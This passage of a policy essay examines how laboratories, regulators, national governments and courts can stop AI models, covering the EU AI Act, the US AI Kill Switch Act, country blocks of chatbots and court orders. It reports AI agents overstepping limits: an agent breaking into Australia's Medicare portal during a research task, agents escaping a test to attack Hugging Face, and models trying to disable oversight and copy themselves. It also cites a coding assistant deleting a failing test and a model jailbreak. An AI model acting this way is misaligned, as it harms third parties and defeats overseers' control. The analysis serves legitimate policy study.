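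Article 79 also depends on a breach, and many of the rules that a system could breach are not yet in force. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent did start on 2 December 2026. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

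### What the Commission has done with its powers

In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says that the AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

The AI Office nevertheless sent formal requests for information within a month. Mondaq dates the first ones to 29 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he may have seen the requests arrive. One set asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints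 and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German report based on one by Heise. The Commission added that in extreme cases it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It was also building secure test environments so it would not have to rely on the companies' own information.

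By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents, including how many had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, with measures ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

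There is no public report of the Commission formally evaluating a model under Article 92 or requesting a withdrawal by early December. Four months after its powers began, it was still gathering facts about incidents from the summer. That pace is defensible for incidents that the companies say they have contained, but we can infer little from it about how the Commission would handle an ongoing one.

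### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Lieu's office argued that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models in June. The bill would give the government a power written specifically for acting against AI models.

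The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that meet two tests. The AI system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that builds someone else's model into its own product can also qualify. The act exempts systems for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use.

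The revenue test could leave out the newest models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means the individual model, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 until 2027 at the earliest. A court might read the phrase more broadly, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year. The gap still matters because outsiders are most likely to discover a flaw in the first weeks after a release.

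Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The bill defines this as any of four events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

1. sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
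2. conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
3. concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
4. a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill gives examples of the last event, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or obtains its own weights without permission. But the definition sets no minimum level of harm. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make a program look finished has arguably pursued an unintended goal, though few people would want Homeland Security to intervene.

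### What an order would involve

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto the order. The order could require any of the measures that companies must be able to carry out, up to a full shutdown, if the action was "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

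A company under an order would have to tell operators and users about it as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. CISA would check this by audit or inspection. The Secretary would report to Congress on the incident and the measures ordered, but the bill sets no deadline.

The bill sets no end date for an order and no procedure for lifting one. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would remain in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. Anthropic needed almost three weeks to produce its fix for Fable 5, so under the bill it would have had to ask for reconsideration long before the fix was ready. It could still have petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Only the company, not its customers, could seek this review.

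After notice and the opportunity for a hearing, a company could owe up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that defied an emergency order for 18 days, the length of the June suspension, could owe up to $360 million.

The bill may not cover either the Hugging Face attack or the June suspension, though Lieu's office presented it as an answer to both. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill exempts testing and covers systems offered to others. OpenAI's agents did leave the test environment, so the government could argue that their later actions were no longer structured testing. The bill is even harder to apply to Fable 5, because it requires an incident that has already happened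 and the government feared a future misuse. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing, no one reported any deaths or damage, and the model had done what its users asked.

The sponsors could fix this by letting the Secretary act on credible evidence of a future serious incident. The bill already uses similar wording where it instructs CISA to consider, in its rules, graduated measures for when there is "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident". It does not use that wording for the power to issue an order.

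### The bill's prospects and its rivals

In late November, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They would then have a Democratic majority in both houses, and Lieu will be fourth in the House Democratic leadership.

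The FRONTIER Act would give comparable power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict a company's AI work if it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The bill applies before harm has occurred, so it might have covered Fable 5 if the government could have shown that a catastrophe was close. Commerce would also have the licensed verifiers' reports, while the Kill Switch Act relies mainly on companies' reports about themselves.

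Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but thinks the Act's emergency power applies too late. It wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. That seems right, because a regulator whose only strong power is suspension may hesitate to use it until the danger is extreme.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a simpler plan in September, a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. They defined it partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". A ban would give a regulator less discretion over whether to act, but someone would still have to decide which systems meet that definition, and laboratories would strongly contest those decisions.

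The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called in November for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. The group did not settle who should hold that authority.

### Slow legislation and fast orders

Congress has been slow to act on AI, while laboratories have been releasing new models every few weeks. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Obernolte complaining in September of a "frustratingly slow process". He and Trahan had split their original 269-page draft into 11 bills because a single bill might have had to go through as many as eight committees. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said AI legislation could not be rushed.

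Once a statute exists, however, a regulator can use it quickly. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have to comply first and argue afterwards, and the EU's urgency exception could allow fast action too. The greater risk is that a statutory threshold will go out of date. A test based on $100 million of computing power may miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train, and CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* calls computing power and revenue poor measures of how dangerous an AI agent is. The sponsors' answer is to update the definitions every year, which would let CISA keep up but also give it much of the discretion that a statute is supposed to limit.

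Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason for *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. His doubt is reasonable for attacks that last minutes or hours, because the laboratory will nearly always act faster. A government order is more useful when the danger lasts for days and the laboratory refuses to act.

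### Capture and political misuse

A regulator can come to serve the companies it oversees, which economists call capture. AI regulators are likely to be vulnerable to it because the people best able to judge a model often work for laboratories or hope to, and because regulators need the laboratories' information. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Cooperation helped companies prepare, and the office's later formal requests suggest that it was still willing to press them. But an agency that depends on providers' own declarations can be misled even if its staff are independent.

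Thierer also worries that companies will meet the government's standard and then stop competing on safety, leaving "a sort of false baseline of safety". This could happen, but voluntary standards are not obviously better. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards when a competitor does, and a legal minimum would at least limit how far it could lower them.

Trump raised a different doubt in September, after Amodei and other leaders had called for slower development. He asked when any industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason to dismiss their warnings, but it also fits the theory of regulatory capture, in which large companies ask for rules because they expect to survive them better than their competitors. The Kill Switch Act's revenue test reduces this danger somewhat by exempting smaller firms.

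Political misuse seems to me the harder objection to answer, and the bill's design makes such misuse more likely. The president can dismiss at will both the Secretary of Homeland Security and the two officials the Secretary must consult. An administration in a dispute with a laboratory could look for an unintended goal in one of the laboratory's models and order a shutdown. Thierer thinks the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency.

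Lieu replies that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". This fairly answers anyone who prefers the current arrangement, in which an administration has already stopped two models by private letter. The report to Congress and court review would make a vindictive order easier to expose. A bill could do more by giving the decision to officials whom the president cannot easily dismiss, or by making an order expire unless a court renews it. The EU has not removed politics either, because the Commission both enforces the AI Act against American companies and negotiates trade with Washington.

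Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down AI systems. Voters could support that ability without agreeing that the Secretary of Homeland Security should control it.

### Whether an off switch helps attackers

CyberScoop's opinion piece compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government a way to read them. Within a year, researchers had found a flaw that let others exploit the government's access. The piece argues that a compulsory shutdown mechanism would likewise be a deliberate weakness that attackers would try to use. It acknowledges that the Clipper Chip put secrets at risk, whereas a kill switch puts the availability of a service at risk.

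The comparison is also weaker because the bill would leave the controls with the company and give CISA no direct connection to them. Laboratories that host their own models can already turn them off, so an attacker who got into those controls could do the same damage today. The law might add some risk by making controls more alike across companies, or by giving attackers a reason to forge an official order, but ordinary security measures seem able to reduce both risks.

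Some critics consider the emergency far-fetched. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday* (2026) dismisses the idea of an AI locking its operators out of its own servers as science fiction. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, replies in effect that models in controlled tests have already tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves elsewhere. If a deployed model might do the same, the company should have a way to stop it that the model cannot reach. This supports the duty to maintain an off switch more directly than the government's power to order its use, and Congress could enact the first without the second.

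The damage from a successful stop is a more serious concern. As banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents, switching off a model could interrupt these services, whether the order comes from an attacker or from the Secretary. The bill tells CISA to consider this risk when it writes its rules, along with ways of moving customers to a backup or an earlier model. But an order has to be proportionate only to the incident, and the bill does not expressly require the Secretary to weigh what customers would lose. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests that businesses may need a second model ready to take over.

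Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that reliable controls will help American companies sell AI: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." But unlike a driver, who controls the brakes, a foreign customer of an American laboratory would have no say over an order from Washington. CyberScoop's piece asks which foreign government would want to run American agents on those terms. Foreign customers already had reason to ask this after the June suspension, when they lost access to both models without any such law.

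## The claims of foreign governments

In June, customers outside the United States lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an order their own governments had no part in. Those governments also claim a say over models, but their options depend on where the model runs and whom it affects. A state can use its own laws to keep a foreign model from its residents. If the laboratory's home government cuts off other countries, an allied state can protest, bargain or look for another supplier. A state harmed by a model running abroad is in the weakest position, because it does not control the servers and may gain nothing by blocking the product at home.

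### Blocking a foreign model at home

A regulator can make a chatbot unavailable in a whole country without acting on the model itself, as Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did in 2023. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, using an emergency power in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Its reasons included a recent leak of users' data, the lack of a legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI could not serve Italian users without processing their data, so it closed ChatGPT to them.

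The Garante then published its conditions for the service's return. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to their data being used in training, and ask users their age. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, after about four weeks. OpenAI offered an objection form to people throughout Europe, so the Italian order had some effect outside Italy.

On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what data they collected and where they kept it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, and set no end date. It had agreed on fixes with OpenAI, but could not easily do the same with companies that denied being subject to the law. Because DeepSeek had published its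 model's weights, an Italian firm could still run a copy on its own servers.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, in January 2026 after people used it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Indonesia acted on 10 January under a 2020 ministerial regulation that makes online services responsible for keeping prohibited content off their systems. Malaysia followed a day later. Its communications regulator treats such images as an offence under the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998. The regulator had already sent two notices to xAI and to X, the social network on which Grok runs, and found that the companies were relying mainly on users to report abuse.

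Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, once the regulator was satisfied with new safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X set out its measures in a letter, but it warned that it could block Grok again if the violations recurred.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on their own networks, but people could get round the blocks with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. Neither country could stop someone abroad from making an image of a woman in Jakarta. In mid-January X said it would stop Grok's account on the platform from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide, and would block the generation of such images where they are illegal. The worldwide restriction probably protected such a woman more than her own government's block did. British, European and Californian authorities were also pressing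 the company, so it is hard to say how much Indonesia and Malaysia contributed to the restriction.

A government can also refuse to buy a foreign model while leaving everyone else free to use it. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes three American orders that exclude DeepSeek's products and services from federal procurement. The Department of Homeland Security, the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued them under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Only the civilian order, published on 20 October 2026, gives reasons. It cites DeepSeek's known technical vulnerabilities and its obligation to give the Chinese government certain access, and warns that the information DeepSeek collects could become "actionable intelligence".

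The civilian order is also broader because it covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek's models. Contractors must make reasonable inquiries into their supply chains. Under the act, a supplier normally has 30 days to object before officials issue an order. Officials must review each order at least once a year, and the exclusion lasts until they rescind it.

A government needs less justification to choose its own suppliers than to forbid other people's purchases, so the missing reasons matter less here than they did in the June letter to Anthropic. Australia had taken a similar step in 2025, when it banned the DeepSeek app from government staff's devices, according to Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations*. The American orders may still affect private customers, because a software company that sells the same product to a federal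 agency and a hospital may find it easier to remove DeepSeek from both versions.

### When the laboratory's own state cuts off its allies

The European Commission responded to the June order by assessing what European users had lost. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". That condition would let Washington stop a dangerous model, but not treat Europeans as a greater risk than Americans. According to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*, the Commission considered such models important for cyber defence but acknowledged their dangers. A European bank that could not use the model to find flaws in its own software was at a disadvantage to an American bank that could.

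National politicians were blunter. mitk.am's *«Զարթոնքի կոչ»* (2026), an Armenian round-up of European reactions, reports that Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a nation dependent on others for its technology could be switched off overnight. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said British researchers, companies and hospitals had been studying or testing the model. According to Anthropic, as reported in CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had also tested Fable 5 before its launch. Yet the British government had no part in the decision to withdraw the model.

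When Commerce began to relax the order, American institutions regained access to Mythos 5 before allies did. Lutnick's stated reasons for lifting the controls concerned Anthropic's safeguards and promises, so there is little sign that the European protests affected the decision.

European researchers disagreed about how to prevent a repeat. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment on the scale of an "Airbus moment". Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5. He wanted it to secure access instead, through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats of trade measures.

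Germany would probably have to rely mainly on Röttger's threats. A contract with Anthropic cannot bind the Commerce Department, and Anthropic's business terms already let the company suspend a service that becomes illegal. A data centre in Frankfurt would give German authorities power over the machines, but the American company operating them would still have to obey an American order. A trade agreement could bind the US government, but the government would have to want something enough in return to sign one.

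Building European models would avoid the problem but take much longer. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said the French laboratory Mistral had "fallen far behind" over two years, and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough electricity to run them. Published weights offer the quickest protection because Washington cannot recall them, but European authorities could not recall them either if the model proved dangerous. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen said nobody should count on companies to keep publishing new weights, so Europe needs several providers of its own.

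Many European businesses had instead been moving towards American suppliers. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* notes that in May the French defence company Thales had agreed with Google Cloud to build a "sovereign cloud" in Germany, and that Telefónica had made a similar deal in Spain. The EU relies on outside providers for over 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, and Raconteur expected little change soon. The deals show that European firms already saw advantages in American suppliers, which one 18-day suspension may not outweigh. Both deals came before the suspension, however, so they do not show how firms reacted to it.

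Australia has since pursued something closer to Röttger's idea. It wants leading AI companies to train and run their models in local data centres, partly to keep the technology accessible during a conflict or diplomatic rupture, according to Head Topics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*. The government had also recently learned that it had little access to the companies or influence with them. It believes local training would give it more "access and influence", Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports. South Korea and India are going further, with large national computing projects and models trained on local data.

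### An agent in Australia's Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. When the agent could not get some of the data it was looking for, it found a way to run commands on the website's server through the public reporting interface, without an account or password.

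The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or took credentials. The agent also visited three other government websites. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia's Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent had behaved on those sites as a member of the public might.

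OpenAI recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of earlier agent runs. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing a mailbox where the public reports security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first dealt with the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach only after nine days. OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

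By then almost three months had passed since the run, so Australia had nothing left to interrupt. Even if officials had noticed the agent that morning, they could have given orders only about their own systems, such as to take the portal offline or block the agent's traffic. Blocking ChatGPT in Australia would not have helped, because the agent was not serving an Australian customer and had reached the portal over the internet from inside OpenAI. To stop the agent itself, Australia would have had to ask OpenAI or the American authorities.

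Prime Minister Anthony Albanese telephoned Sam Altman after learning of the breach. He expressed "Australia's extreme concern" and complained about the late notice, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI offered technical help and later apologised. Australia's own monitoring was also at fault, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why its systems had missed the breach.

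Australia has criminal jurisdiction over some computer offences committed from abroad if their results occur in Australia, but proving intent is difficult. Under the Australian Criminal Code, a person commits the basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data only if they intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had asked for statistics, and the company says its models took actions it did not intend. A court cannot convict an AI agent, regardless of whether the agent registered the refusals.

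The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. No court has decided that question, and Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked about it.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned, but did not publish the review. One recommendation was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model causes harm and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would have to show poor precautions rather than guilty intent. Albanese also promised legislation in 2027 and an AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties.

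Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists six duties that the Australian government may impose on AI companies, including rapid notice of incidents and independent evaluation of models. None requires a company to stop a model when Australia asks. A company that wants to keep its Australian customers might still stop one to avoid a penalty. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubts that fines would be enough for companies this wealthy and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable.

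Faster reporting would help, but less than the outrage in September suggested. OpenAI took nearly two months to find the breach, so even if it had been required to report the breach as soon as it knew, the news would not have come until August. Australia can ask for a stop while an agent is still active only if the laboratory is watching the agent at the time.

Governments that trust each other less also need a way to have that conversation. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an American agent got into a Chinese hospital's network, China could use such a channel to ask whether the attack was deliberate and to request that the United States have the agent stopped. This could prevent retaliation for an accident. But the channel gives neither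 government authority over the other country's laboratories, and each would have to decide how much to believe the other's explanation.

### How far one state's order may reach

Courts have already considered whether one country can tell an internet company what to do everywhere. In 2015 the French data protection authority, CNIL, ordered Google to remove links from its search results worldwide when people had a right under EU law to have them removed from searches for their names. Google removed the links from its European sites and offered to hide them from people searching from the country concerned, but refused to remove them everywhere, and CNIL fined it €100,000.

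In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law did not require Google to remove links worldwide. Google had to remove them from its versions for all member states and take measures that prevented, or at least seriously discouraged, people in the EU from reaching them through a foreign version. The court noted that many countries do not recognise a right to have links removed, and that countries balance privacy against access to information differently. A national authority may still order worldwide removal after weighing those interests.

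The Supreme Court of Canada had upheld a worldwide order two years earlier, in *Google v. Equustek* (2017). Equustek, which makes networking equipment, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of using its trade secrets to make a competing product. Datalink ignored court orders, left British Columbia and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed hundreds of individual pages from its Canadian results, but Datalink moved its products to new pages, and most of its sales were outside Canada. A majority of the judges therefore concluded that only worldwide removal of Datalink's sites from Google's results would prevent the harm.

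The Canadian court said Google could ask for a change if the order required it to break another country's law. Google then persuaded a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable in the United States. The court in British Columbia kept its order because the American ruling did not show that Google would break any law by complying. A country can therefore issue a valid worldwide order that a company's home courts refuse to enforce, and the company may still comply if it does enough business in that country.

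The two judgments differ partly because the harms did. A person in Lyon gets most of the benefit of a removed link if people around her cannot find it, but Equustek was losing sales all over the world. Likewise, if the harm comes from what local users ask a chatbot to do, a local block or filter will usually be enough. Laboratories can apply one fairly easily because it depends on a user's location, whereas the June order depended on nationality. Retraining the weights, by contrast, changes the model for everyone unless the laboratory keeps two versions.

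The Medicare breach is closer to *Equustek*, because restrictions on Australian users would have had no effect on the agent. But the Canadian order, though it applied worldwide, concerned only one seller's websites. The equivalent would be an order that OpenAI end that run, or keep its agents out of Australian government systems unless they have permission. Such an order would not justify withdrawing the model from customers in Brazil.

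### Territorial authority and its limits

The case for letting each state decide what reaches its residents is that those residents live with the consequences and can vote the government out. A parent in Kuala Lumpur has no vote in California, where xAI's managers decide which images Grok may generate. A state that blocks a model at home also mainly affects its own voters, who can complain if the block was a mistake.

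Critics object that such decisions will make users' access depend on their country. If fifty governments each demand their own filters, a laboratory may leave the smaller markets, and residents there will lose tools that competitors abroad still have. People determined to misuse the model can use a VPN, so a national block mostly affects people who comply with it.

Territorial blocks did not create this problem, though the objection is reasonable. Laboratories already vary access by country for their own reasons, and makers of cars and medicines have long dealt with different national rules. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks and Grok in Malaysia for 12 days, which suggests that a block can be short if the authority states its requirements and the company is willing to meet them. DeepSeek was not willing to meet the Garante's.

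A more serious danger is that one state's rules will govern everyone. The Italian order led to a new privacy option for people across Europe, which few of them are likely to resent. But a government that dislikes what a model says about its history could demand a worldwide filter. If laboratories obeyed every such order, their models would eventually say only what the strictest governments allowed. The restraint in *Google v. CNIL* guards against this, and it seems right for disputes about speech and privacy, on which countries have good reasons to differ.

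Nearly every country treats breaking into a government's server as a crime, so an Australian order against it would not impose peculiarly Australian values on anyone. The facts could still be in dispute, because a state might accuse an agent of hacking when it had only collected public pages. A state therefore has a much stronger claim to stop particular conduct against its own systems than to withdraw a model altogether. If it wants the model withdrawn, it should normally have to persuade the laboratory or the home government.

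The home government may refuse, perhaps because it uses the model itself or is in a dispute with the state making the request. Cyprus Mail notes that Washington had already criticised Australia's rules for technology companies, including its ban on social media for children under 16. But after their own order in June, American officials would find it awkward to argue that no country's order may affect customers elsewhere.

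## What a court can do that a firm or regulator cannot

A court can bind a company that would rather keep its discretion, and it can overturn a government's order to stop a model. But judges have much less freedom to act than a laboratory, which can withdraw a model because its staff are worried, or a government, which may act on secret intelligence. Judges can act only after someone sues, and they can order a stop only to deal with a breach of the law, so they are a poor first defence against a dangerous model.

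### How a case reaches a decision

To have standing in a US federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury, or face one soon, that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. If a hospital had sued in June because it feared that criminals would use Fable 5 against its network, it would probably have lacked standing, because its injury depended on what strangers might do later. It would have had a better case after an attack that it could trace to the model. State attorneys general often face fewer limits in their own states' courts, because statutes let them sue on the public's behalf.

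The dispute must also still exist when the court rules. A federal appeals court in Boston restated in its *Order dismissing appeal as moot* (2026) that judges must dismiss a case as moot once the issues are "no longer live" or the parties have no legal interest in the outcome. A government can therefore end many lawsuits by withdrawing the challenged measure.

In court, both sides argue from a record that each can contest. Anthropic had no such chance in June, when officials gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Judges also share their concerns with the lawyers. Before the final hearing in Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon, Judge Rita Lin sent both sides five questions to prepare for, according to a live report by Lawfare. When the defendant is a government agency, the judge normally looks only at the reasons and evidence the agency had when it acted, so officials can't defend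 a weak decision later with a better explanation.

The plaintiff must then show a legal wrong. Even if an evaluator proved that a model helps people attack power stations, a judge could not intervene unless a statute, contract or common-law duty forbade the company to offer it. The order must also fit the wrong. If a company broke the law by collecting children's data, a judge can order it to stop, but would struggle to justify closing the service to adults.

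| | Laboratory | Regulator | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | Its own suspicion | Its own inquiry, or a report or alert | A lawsuit by someone with standing |
| What it must find | Very little, under most customer contracts | The conditions in its statute | A breach of law, or a likely one for an interim order |
| Whom it hears first | Whomever it chooses | Usually the company, except in an emergency | Usually both sides |
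| Whom it can cut off | Any of its own users | Users within its legal reach | Users whose access is part of the wrong |
| Whose stops it can undo | Its own | Its own | A government's, and sometimes a laboratory's |

A laboratory's own stop is the hardest kind for a court to undo. Cursor or Real America's Voice could in principle have sued OpenAI for cutting them off, but such a suit would usually fail because of the company's terms. Government stops are easier to challenge because officials need legal authority for everything they do.

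### The test for an interim order

A full lawsuit takes months or years, so the most important ruling about a model often comes near the start. A plaintiff can ask for a temporary restraining order, which lasts days or weeks, or a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case. The Supreme Court set out the modern federal test for the second in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The plaintiff must show that:

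1. it is likely to win the case;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
3. the balance of hardships between the parties favours it;
4. the order would be in the public interest.

Harm is irreparable if the court could not make up for it at the end of the case, usually because money would be inadequate or the plaintiff could not recover it. When the government is the defendant, judges generally treat the third and fourth parts as one question. (A plaintiff who wins may also have to post security against the other side's losses.)

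The test that a customer would have to pass to get a model back comes from *Winter*, itself a national security case. Environmental groups had won limits on the US Navy's use of sonar in training off California because the sonar could injure whales. The Supreme Court removed the disputed limits, holding that the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the possible harm to the animals.

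In the European Union, a laboratory that wanted to suspend a Commission decision against its model would apply to the General Court in Luxembourg. It would have to show a plausible legal case, an urgent need to avoid serious and irreparable harm, and a balance of interests in its favour. The first requirement is easier to meet than its American equivalent, since the case only has to look serious. The second can be harder, because the court seldom counts lost money as irreparable unless the loss threatens the company's survival or its place in the market.

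### A court that orders a stop: one account in San Francisco

In April 2026 a woman suing anonymously asked a California state court to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), her complaint alleged that GPT-4o had fed his delusions about her and encouraged him to send her death threats. He had used it to produce false clinical reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. Police had arrested him in January over bomb threats. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, and he had recently left a mental health facility because of what the lawsuit called a procedural failure by the state.

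According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system flagged his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. A member of the safety team reviewed the account the next day, decided the suspension was a mistake and restored access, although the chats named people he was targeting. The woman later sent OpenAI a notice of abuse and says the company did nothing. OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation.

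She sued a day later. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn issued a temporary restraining order that required OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction. The outcome of that hearing is unclear. Kahn also told OpenAI to give the woman's lawyers copies of the man's chat logs by 17 April.

Kahn's order mattered even though the account was already locked, because OpenAI had allegedly reversed a suspension of the same account once before. Until 6 May, it could not do so again without defying a judge. A laboratory cannot easily bind itself in this way, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its pledge to pause. The order for the chat logs also gave the plaintiff evidence that only OpenAI held.

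The order placed almost no burden on OpenAI, and it affected only one person, who was not the defendant. It also had an obvious gap, since that person could open another ChatGPT account under a different name or use another chatbot.

### Florida's request to stop a company's development

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for much more when he sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) rests on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets governments act against conditions that harm the community. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither, and that the chatbot has helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and collected children's data without parental oversight. He says tens of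 thousands of its users in Florida are under 13. He also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable.

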